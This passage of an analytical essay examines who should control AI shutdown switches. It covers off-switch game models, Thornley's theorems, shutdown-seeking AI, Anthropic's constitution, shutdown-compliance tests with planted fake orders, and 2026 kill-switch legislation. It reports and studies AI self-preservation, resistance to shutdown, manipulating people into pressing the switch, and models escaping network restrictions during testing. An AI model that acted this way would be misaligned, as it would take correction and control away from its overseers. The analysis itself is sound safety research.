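The robot in the game cares about shutdown only because it can't help anyone while it is off, whereas Ruth cares for her own sake.

Suppose the robot loses a further amount *v* whenever it is off, whoever pressed the switch. Take the first example again, with a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −20, and a director who stops every bad action:

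| How much the robot minds being off (*v*) | Waiting is better than acting if *m* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% |
| 5 | 43% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 0% |

If a robot loses 20 by being off, shutdown is as bad for it as the harm a bad action would do, so it has no reason to wait even for an honest human. With smaller values of *v* it may still wait, but it tolerates less misuse because it now loses more from each misused press.

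The robot's own trigger also becomes less useful to it. In the example where the trigger was worth 1.8, the robot switches itself off only if *v* is below 4. Between 4 and about 16.7, it prefers to wait and let the person at the switch decide. Above that, it prefers to disable the switch and act, although it expects the action to do harm. The trigger still doesn't protect the robot against misuse, since it loses *v* whether it presses or the director does.

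It is hard to say how much real AI systems will mind. Thorstad doubts the claim that agents with almost any goal will try to survive, because something can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. Ruth wants to develop antidotes and to avoid hurting her colleagues. During an attack, staying awake might help the first goal a little and harm the second a great deal. To predict her choice, we would need to know how much she values each goal.

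An agent could also come to value survival in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way this might happen. If designers want an agent to shut down, but a flaw in its learning also rewards it for each step towards shutdown, the agent may have an incentive to stay on and keep collecting that reward. It would be hard to tell what such a system valued by observing it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that picking "keep" over "stop" in invented scenarios does not show that a model has a motive to preserve itself.

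Suspicion can make matters worse when an agent does put its own survival first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that whether a self-interested system accepts human control depends on how much it values the future, how likely it thinks shutdown is, and what it would lose by resisting. If it suspects misuse, it will think shutdown more likely and have more incentive to resist. If it would lose nothing by resisting, the model has no stable cooperative outcome, because people who foresee the resistance will shut the system down first. Ruth's foil could likewise bring on the shutdown it was meant to prevent. If the duty officer notices it, the director has a legitimate reason to have her put under at once, because a technician who has secretly disabled her implant is a danger to her colleagues.

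## Whether an AI should be able to cause its own shutdown

The station could give Ruth a wristband without worrying much about how often she would press it, because she usually prefers to be awake. Designers can't assume that an AI system will usually prefer to stay on. A system that presses its own button all the time is merely useless, but one whose goals favor being off and that has no button may try to get the people who have one to press it.

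### What a corrigible agent has to do

As Soares and colleagues define it, a corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and stays correctable as it changes.

Soares and colleagues wanted to give an agent with a shutdown button goals that created no incentive to prevent or cause a press. They also wanted the agent to pass this behaviour on to any new system it built. None of the proposals they examined met all of these requirements.

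*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how an agent could have a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the designers score an agent on how well it follows instructions until someone presses the shutdown button, and on how cleanly it shuts down afterward. If it expects 6 points from following instructions and 9 from shutting down, it has a reason to frighten the user into pressing the button. If the scores are reversed, it has a reason to stop the user from pressing it.

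The designers could make carrying on with the task and being shut down both worth 6 points. That works until a setback leaves the agent expecting only 3 points from carrying on, and it once again wants someone to press the switch. Some cleverer schemes amount to making the agent plan as though nobody will ever press it. Such an agent has a reason to frighten the user into pressing the switch after every setback, because if setbacks always lead to a press, and it plans as though presses never happen, it can also plan as though setbacks never happen. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes workshops on this problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, that produced no really good answer.

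Ruth could behave like this too. If she badly wanted to go under and the duty officer kept refusing her, she could fake an attack and smash glassware until the officer pressed the switch. With a wristband she would have no reason to, because she could put herself under. Giving the subject its own trigger might therefore prevent some of the manipulation that the ban on causing shutdown is meant to prevent.

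### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley proved a more general result. In his setting, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 30% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. With some invented values for being on and off, the average results are:

| The agent's values | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
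|---|---|---|---|
| On is worth 10, off is worth 4 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| On is worth 4, off is worth 10 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 9.4 |
| Both are worth 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Only an agent with no preference between being on and being off has no reason to interfere with the switch. An agent that prefers to be on does best by preventing the switch from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off does best by causing it to be pressed.

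Thornley's first theorem reaches this conclusion without assigning numbers to outcomes. It has six premises about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. It looks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
3. It doesn't mind, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
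5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A rather than B.

The agent looks ahead, so it treats each of its three actions as a gamble between being on and being off. Because it doesn't mind having interfered, the value it places on either outcome doesn't depend on which action led to it. The actions therefore differ only in their odds, and the agent chooses the one most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

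A second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have to care whether it is on or off, which limits the obvious solution of building one that doesn't. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. It isn't much use unless it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Then if it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to that short run. So each short run can have at most one long run that the agent likes equally well. If the agent can compare every short run with every long run, it must therefore have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

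The first theorem also assumes that the agent loses nothing by interfering, but a loss may not deter it. Thornley shows that if the agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today, it would give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101.

The third premise looks easiest to attack, since designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley replies that nobody could be confident the training had worked. The agent might have learned to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to stop it when interfering is unusually tempting.

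Suspicion could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent doesn't care whether it is on or off as long as it trusts its controller. If it then learns that the controller will tamper with it while it is off, it will prefer to be on and, by the theorem, will try to prevent the switch from being pressed. Giving the agent its own trigger wouldn't change this, because it wouldn't want to shut itself down.

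### If someone has asked it to stop

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the ground, but would rather drop it once Thorstad says to. An AI system might similarly prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when someone asks.

A shutdown request might change the agent's preference by giving it evidence of danger. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it ends in disaster, while being off is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9 on average. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth about −40, and the agent would rather be off. The off-switch game relies on the same effect. An agent that cares about people's wishes might also be happy to run when nobody objects, but not against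 an explicit request.

This doesn't refute the theorem. On Thornley's premises, an agent that now prefers to be off will try to get its off switch pressed. Thorstad accepts this because his version of the shutdown problem drops the ban on causing shutdown requests. He doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. On a smaller scale, if the system that runs the station's ventilation detects that it is about to pump nerve gas into the canteen, nobody would want it to stay neutral about its off switch.

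Thorstad's argument works only for an agent that takes people's warnings seriously or cares about their wishes. He thinks anyone who predicts catastrophe should have to defend the assumption that an agent would do neither, since even an agent that is far from perfectly obedient may heed an emphatic warning. That seems right when the warning is honest, but an AI system that distrusted its controller could discount the controller's request, as Ruth would discount the director's on the morning of the audit.

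Thorstad also argues that the fear of shutdown resistance has led researchers to accept solutions that sacrifice too much performance. His example is a training method developed by Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, which drops the assumption that an agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent wants to collect as many coins as possible in a run of any given length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. In simple grid worlds, agents trained this way learned to choose each length about equally often and to do nearly as well as possible within it.

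Suppose a short run yields 2 coins and a long one yields 100. An ordinary agent chooses the long run and gets 100, while the trained agent chooses each half the time and averages 51. This loss grows without limit as the long run yields more coins.

Safety requires some of this loss, because designers fear an agent that will do anything for a longer run. The loss seems harder to justify if the agent only had to plug in its charger to keep running. An agent that never prefers a shorter or longer run for its own sake would have little use for a trigger of its own or a veto.

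### An AI that wants to be off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down. A system with free access to its own off-button would just press it, which is safe but useless. The designers would therefore restrict access, for instance by locking the button in a safe that the system could open after it had done enough work.

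The safe also works as a tripwire. If the designers worry that the system will learn to hack, they could give the safe a code that only a skilled hacker could break. A system that learned to hack would then use that skill to reach the button rather than to harm anyone. If they worry about the system going online, they could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is much easier to define and reward than something like human flourishing. They add that a system with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep making more in case it had miscounted, while a system that has shut down can't do anything further to make sure it has succeeded.

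The training could still go wrong. If the system learned to value pressing the button rather than being off, it would have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. If it regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, it might do enormous damage to make sure none survived. It might also resist attempts to change its goal, because a new goal could make it less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson therefore don't claim that it would be corrigible, only that it would let people shut it down.

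Soares and colleagues raised the main objection, that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off. It might hurt them while doing so, or they might switch it off so often that they got no work out of it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can learn from such failures, because the system is off once it succeeds. If it produces disturbing pictures when its users want cute animals, the designers can start again and make misbehaviour a worse way to get shut down than work. They might use a slow shutdown, which leaves the system partly on but with too little computing power to manipulate anyone.

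For example, suppose being off is worth 100 to the system today and loses 5% of its value for each day the system has to wait. If its tasks take ten days, doing them is worth about 60. Frightening someone into pressing the switch takes one day, so it is worth 95. But if the designers respond to threats with twenty days of near-shutdown before the full shutdown, a threat is worth only about 34, and the system does better by working.

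This works only if the designers notice the manipulation, and a subtle argument for pressing the button may not look like manipulation. They must also be able to recover from the first attempt. Goldstein and Robinson allow that no barrier may work against a superintelligent system, though they think this would be hard to show. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems to test a development process, then switching to systems with other goals. The later systems would have no reason to manipulate people into pressing the button, but they would also lack a tripwire.

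If an AI system's goal is to be shut down, a controller who shut it down for a bad reason would still be fulfilling that goal, although people who relied on the system might suffer. A controller who never let it shut down would be a greater threat to it. Being able to trigger its own shutdown would protect the system against that, but its designers have to keep the trigger out of its reach, because otherwise it would shut itself down before doing any work.

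### Which powers the proposals allow

None of these proposals was written with all three of Ruth's possible powers in mind, but their requirements imply something about each:

| Proposal | Own trigger | Request | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | The agent should have no incentive to use it | Acceptable if it is honest and the agent isn't angling for shutdown | Ruled out |
| Thornley | Using it counts as causing shutdown | Unclear | Ruled out |
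| Thorstad | Allowed | Allowed | Ruled out where the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe |
| Goldstein and Robinson | Essential, but behind a barrier | Allowed, but a likely route for manipulation | Of no use to the agent |

Thornley's definitions leave it unclear whether an AI system that asks to be shut down counts as causing a press of the button. He describes causing a press as an action that makes a press more likely and challenges people's control of the button. An honest request makes a press more likely but arguably does not challenge that control, since the duty officer can still refuse. It would be odd to forbid an AI system from reporting a dangerous fault in itself merely because someone might then switch it off.

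The proposals differ most on whether an AI should be able to trigger its own shutdown. The dispute is about whether the system would be safe and useful, and none of the proposals offers this ability as protection against a bad controller. A veto over shutdown would offer some protection, but Thorstad's is the only proposal that could allow an agent that wants to stay on to have one, and only where the agent's actions would not lead to existential catastrophe.

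### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants its models to have, also rejects a veto over being stopped. If an appropriate controller tries to stop Claude from doing something, or to pause the model entirely, Claude should not resist by illegitimate means such as lying, sabotage or copying itself out of the company's control. The constitution asks for this "during the current phase of development", which suggests that the company might relax the rule later.

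The constitution lets Claude express strong disagreement through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, much as a conscientious objector may refuse to fight. Under the same rules, Ruth could tell the duty officer that the director is a crook and refuse to falsify readings for him, but she could not put the foil on her implant.

According to *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the constitution also ranks Anthropic above the businesses that build on Claude, and those businesses above ordinary users. It gives final authority to the company's "legitimate decision-making processes", so an employee who bypassed those processes presumably could not claim that authority merely by working there.

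If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's own official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not resist shutdown, so a thief could still switch it off.

This leaves Claude with no protection of its own against misuse of the switch. If a company wanted to shut it down for a bad reason, Claude could at most object.

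### When the suspicion is wrong

The case for accepting this is that an AI system may suspect misuse when there isn't any. Suppose it receives 1,000 shutdown orders, 10 of which are misuse. It recognises nine of the 10, but also wrongly suspects 5% of the 990 proper orders, or about 50. If it resists every order it suspects, it resists about 59, and roughly 85% of those are proper. Even if it wrongly suspected only 1% of the proper orders, it would resist slightly more proper orders than improper ones.

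Given the 5% figure, resisting does more good than harm only if complying with a misused shutdown is at least 5.5 times as bad as resisting a proper one. That might be true of Ruth on the morning of the audit, but it is much less likely to be true of a powerful AI system if some of the orders it would resist are attempts to stop a disaster.

A system that resists shutdown when it suspects misuse is also easy to exploit. A thief who wanted to keep it running would only have to convince it that its real controllers were corrupt.

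Recent tests suggest that most models usually stop when told to, at least in the middle of ordinary programming work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models 63,000 times. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases across three sets of tasks, and the highest rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%. Some models resisted far more often in earlier experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, but Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared when Google DeepMind researchers gave three leading models clearer instructions or a reason for the shutdown.

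These tests don't show what a model would do if it had good evidence against its controller. Biyani and colleagues also note that theirs would miss a model that kept people from ordering a shutdown.

The researchers tested whether models would obey people who had no right to stop them. They planted fake shutdown orders in files the models were reading and gave the models no way to check who had sent an order. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake orders. Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none, but on the same set of tasks it failed to obey 47.5% of genuine orders, compared with Gemini's 4%. When models couldn't check who had sent an order, those that were less likely to obey fake orders also tended to be less likely to obey genuine ones.

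In their main tests, Biyani and colleagues let the models check a digital signature on each order, and most models then obeyed genuine orders more often. A signature would help against a thief or an impostor, but it wouldn't help Ruth, because the director's order does come from the director.

### If the AI has interests of its own

The discussion so far assumes that an AI system endangers people by resisting a shutdown order and loses nothing by accepting one. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI systems have moral status, making them safe could easily wrong them. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain based on scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers test her in simulated worlds, deceive her about where she is, alter her when she makes bad choices and delete copies of her.

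Bradley and Saad object to justifying the deletions as self-defence, because many of the deleted copies posed no immediate threat and the makers created whatever danger there was. They compare deleting such copies to assassinating innocent scientists for abilities that could one day cause a catastrophe. Keeping backups might help, but someone would have to ensure that they were never destroyed.

Another defence would be to make Emma want what happens to her. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would make it right. She can't consent in advance to the process that produces her consent, and her consent isn't informed if her makers are deceiving her. They also discuss an imaginary space probe whose designers give it a joyful desire to plunge into the sun. Building the probe may be wrong if its mission is trivial, or if it never has a chance to reflect on its values and change them.

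The same objection might apply to a shutdown-seeking AI. If it has moral status, its desire to be off doesn't settle whether switching it off is acceptable, because its designers gave it that desire for their own purposes. Keeping it on isn't obviously acceptable either, since the designers would be withholding the only thing it wants in order to make it work.

This matters even if we aren't sure that an AI system has moral status. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's would mean that her makers had to justify how they treat her. If they delete 10,000 copies of her, and each deletion has a 1% chance of being as bad as killing a person, the expected harm is equal to 100 deaths. We can think that her makers should have a good reason for doing this without making every decision by expected value.

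However, Bradley and Saad don't conclude that a dangerous AI system should have a veto. They see a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems with moral status until people have resolved the ethical problems, and they reject creating unaligned systems instead. If such a system already exists, its controller could pause it rather than delete it. A wrongful shutdown could then be corrected, as long as someone other than the controller could order the restart.

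## Who has authority over the switch

Suppose the station destroys the duty officer's transmitter, so that only Ruth's wristband can trigger her implant. On the morning of the audit, the director orders her to trigger it. If she refuses, he will sack her for disobeying a safety instruction, and security will walk her out before the auditor arrives. The director can keep her from talking to the auditor whether or not she obeys, even though she holds the only trigger.

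Holding a trigger is different from having authority over its use. The holder can cause a shutdown, while whoever has authority can order the holder to do it and punish a refusal. In the Maryland courtroom, the deputy held the trigger for the stun-cuff and Judge Nalley had authority over it. Giving these roles to different people offers the subject some protection, because the holder may refuse an improper order. But a holder who would lose a job or pay a large fine for refusing may well obey.

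An AI company controls the switch for the models on its own servers. A government that wants a model turned off has to order the company to do it, unless officials can disable the chips directly. In 2026, American politicians argued over whether to create a special power to give such orders. An order under an older power had already led a company to shut down two models.

### The directive of June 2026

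On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The company disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running.

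CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign nationals. American customers therefore lost access to models that the government had not forbidden them to use. If a company can only switch a model off for everyone, an order that covers some users may cut off all of them.

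The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the ban covered some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, but said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak.

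Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that no company could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But the detailed explanation for it comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small.

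### What would make the order misuse

Even if all of Anthropic's objections are right, they don't show that the switch was misused. Export controls exist partly to keep dangerous technology away from foreign adversaries, so an official who sincerely feared that foreign hackers would exploit Fable 5 had a proper reason to act. If the fear was exaggerated, the shutdown was wrongful, but it was a mistake rather than misuse.

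To decide whether the order was misuse, we would need to know what evidence officials had when they sent the letter, whether they believed it, whether anyone involved had another motive, and what the government wanted before it would lift the order. The reported reason would explain a demand that Anthropic fix the jailbreak, but not a demand for an unrelated favour.

The date, the scope, the kind of legal power and Anthropic's version of the reason are public. The letter would not settle the question, because Anthropic says it left out the details, but the officials' internal records might.

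Anthropic's comparison with other models would be easier to test, because outsiders who knew the technique could try it on GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 did equally well, singling out Fable 5 would look inconsistent. That would be some evidence of another motive, but officials might have received a report about one model and acted before checking the others.

When Anthropic shut down the models, the government was controlling the company rather than the models. Anthropic had been free to switch off Fable 5 whenever it liked, but that freedom did not protect it from the order and allowed it to comply so quickly. The personnel office's argument therefore fails for a company as well as for Ruth.

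Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) likewise treated the episode as further evidence that the United States needed a more stable regulatory system. A bill introduced the following month would provide a statutory process, but it would not cover orders like this one.

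### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would leave the trigger with the company but give the Secretary of Homeland Security authority over it. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if a company sold access to the system and made at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system from answering, cut off particular users and shut it down entirely. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that officials would get no direct access to a company's servers.

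The secretary could give an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
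- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting or getting hold of its own weights.

Some of these grounds are narrow. If a system seems about to kill ten people but has shown no other sign of trouble, the secretary would have to wait, because it has not yet killed them. The last ground is much looser because it requires no harm, so an official looking for an excuse to use the switch would probably start with it. For example, a scheduling program that learned to keep its users chatting when its developer wanted them to finish quickly might count as pursuing an unintended goal.

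The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. According to Fox News, OpenAI models broke through network restrictions during an internal test in July 2026 and compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Lawmakers cited this breach in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), but OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers it because it happened during testing. Officials could reply that the test stopped being a test once the models reached the internet.

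One of the models was also still unreleased, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A model that nobody can buy has earned nothing, so the bill might not cover it unless officials counted it as part of an older product. The secretary would have to update the definitions each year and could use those updates to try to close this gap.

After an order, the company would have to keep the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The secretary would then check compliance and report to Congress. Keeping the weights would allow the model to be restarted later, though the bill sets no end date for an order.

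Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. If Anthropic had received such an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and petitioned at the last moment, it might have waited until 19 June for the official who issued the order to answer. It could also have gone to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Users who lost the service would have no right of appeal.

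The bill allows fines of up to $20 million a day for a company that disobeys an emergency order, but sets no penalty for an official who gives an improper one.

The model gets no power to object, and resistance could make its position worse. The last ground includes subverting a shutdown mechanism, with no exception for improper orders. A model that resisted an unlawful order would therefore give the secretary a proper reason to shut it down, even though the first ground covers interference only with a *lawful* instruction. Ruth's foil would give the director a proper reason in much the same way.

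### A button for companies and a report for California

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, by contrast, would keep the government out of the decision. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that developers would need a kill switch to sell an advanced model in the United States, but that the companies would be responsible for using it. This would protect a company from political orders. It would not protect a model from a company that wants to get rid of it, and it would do little to protect bystanders if the company would rather keep earning money.

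Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) describes an executive order of 18 September in which Governor Gavin Newsom of California told a state agency to convene experts and recommend changes to the law. One task was to advance a kill switch that independent organisations would keep testing. The order did not require anyone to install a switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, so it set no grounds, appeals or penalties for using one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down.

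The agency's report came out in November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises its proposal to let state officials halt a model if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that officials could act only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger.

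| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to shut models down | Companies with large, high-earning systems | Companies selling advanced models in the US | Major developers of advanced models |
| Who could order it | Secretary of Homeland Security | Nobody outside the company | State officials, if the developer can't or won't act |
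| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | The company decides | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control |
| Notice and review | No notice required beforehand; petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days | No government order to review | Immediate effect; the developer can ask a court to suspend the order |
| Penalty for an improper order | None | No government order to penalise | None reported; the state would investigate after every order |

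California's grounds concern future harm, so they would allow an order before anyone died. They also depend more on prediction, and it is hard to prove that a catastrophe was never imminent. The condition that the developer must have failed to act offers limited protection, because a developer who honestly thinks nothing is wrong also "won't" shut the model down. It would still give the developer a chance to propose a milder measure.

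The chance to have a court suspend an order may be the better protection. California's law on phone cutoffs allows a cutoff before a judge approves it only in an emergency. The AI proposal assumes an emergency from the start, so a judge would see the evidence only after the model was off.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that, under the plan, independent bodies would test whether models can resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves elsewhere. The report also acknowledges that models already running on other people's servers would be hard to stop.

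### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, none of these proposals had given an official the power to order a shutdown. Digital Policy Alert lists the AI Kill Switch Act as still under deliberation. Kennedy tried to speed his bill through the Senate on 16 September, but this required every senator's consent and Rand Paul objected. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea because it could cause further delay. Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first, though members could reintroduce them.

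The Congress elected in November may be more favourable to kill switches. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in both chambers might support them. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto a bill. Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so even if all of them voted to override a veto, they would need up to 40 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

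In California, Newsom said on 23 November that he wanted the legislature to pass the proposals within 30 days, but its session ended a week later. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026) reported that the new legislature was due to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then break until 4 January, when Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that Newsom planned another order so that agencies could start preparing for laws that had not yet passed. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

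### Why give a government the power

The case for public authority starts with the company's incentive to leave a model on even when the expected harm exceeds the profit. Suppose a model earns a company $40 million a day in profit, and each further day carries a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a day. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $10 million a day, so leaving the model on gives it an expected gain of $30 million a day, despite an expected net loss of $60 million a day to everyone combined, including the company.

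The Kill Switch Act's fine might not change the company's mind, because on these figures the company could pay the maximum of $20 million a day and still be $10 million ahead. The bill also lets the government sue, and a company that openly defied an emergency order would risk its reputation and its other dealings with officials. But in this example, a fixed daily fine is least effective for the most profitable systems, which may also have the most users.

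Newsom accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Rubenstein argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026) that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people themselves.

Speed is the other part of the case. If Ruth is strangling a colleague, the duty officer can't wait for a hearing. An AI system might do its damage within hours, and a court that had to hear both sides first could easily take longer. That is a good reason to review some orders afterwards, but not to have the official who gave the order hear the first appeal.

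### Political use

A government may want to shut down a model because it answers questions about a minister's finances, or because the company behind it has supported a rival party. Four days before the Anthropic directive, Heath (2026) objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's AI executive order relied on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass judicial accountability.

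Supporters of a kill-switch law can reply that listed grounds, proportionate measures and court review would leave less room for political use than broad discretion does. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that undefined triggers leave people unsure what evidence justifies a shutdown. That objection applies only partly to the House bill, because "at least ten deaths" is easy enough to test, though "a goal that nobody intended" is not.

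The reply's larger weakness is that nothing in the Kill Switch Act would stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again. A jailbreak like the one Anthropic described probably wouldn't count as a covered incident under the Act, so an official who wanted to act on it could use export controls instead. The Act would have the same flaw as Ruth's wristband, which left the duty officer's transmitter working.

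Congress could fix this by making the new process the only way to order an emergency shutdown. Every such order would then have to meet the process's grounds, and companies could appeal it, but the government would lose a power that it might need for a danger the drafters didn't foresee. Keeping the older powers is probably better if officials are more likely to miss a real disaster than to invent one.

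### Attackers and dependent services

If a company accepts shutdown orders, an attacker can try to forge one. Under the Kill Switch Act, a hacker who broke into Homeland Security could not switch off a model directly, because the company would still have to do it, but a convincing false order might be enough to make the company act. Its staff would have to weigh a few hours of lost service against a possible fine of $20 million a day, and many would comply before checking that the order was real.

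The bill would help people discover a fake order, because a company has to confirm to the secretary that it has obeyed. The secretary's staff should notice a confirmation of an order that nobody gave, but the model would already be off. A company could prevent more of these mistakes by checking every order through a second channel, provided that the check took minutes and someone was available to respond.

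Shutting down a model may also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. If such software depends on a model that is shut down at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the hospital needs another way to check prescriptions that evening.

The June shutdown was milder than it could have been because Anthropic's older models stayed on, and some customers could presumably switch to them. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have to consider partial measures when writing the rules, such as slowing a model down or moving services to an earlier version, as well as the risk to critical infrastructure. But this requirement doesn't guarantee that a backup will exist, and an earlier version may share the fault that led to the order.

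Customers' dependence on a model can also protect the company from misuse of the switch. An official who switches off a model that hospitals rely on will have to answer to the hospitals as well as to the company. But the hospitals will be angry even if the order is justified, so the official may also hesitate in a real emergency.

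## Safeguards that limit misuse, and their costs

An official who switches off a hospital's model has to answer to the hospital. Ruth has no such ally, so her protection has to come from how the switch works and the rules for using it. The station can choose from several safeguards that would each stop some misuse, but most would also make the switch less reliable when Ruth is dangerous.

### Two keys out of three

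Suppose the station gives a third button to a doctor in another city, who watches Ruth on the same monitor as the duty officer. Under a *two-of-three rule*, the implant acts only if at least two of Ruth, the duty officer and the doctor press their buttons. As before, the duty officer presses wrongly 2% of the time and misses 10% of real emergencies, while Ruth presses wrongly 1% of the time and misses 30%. The doctor has the same error rates as the duty officer.

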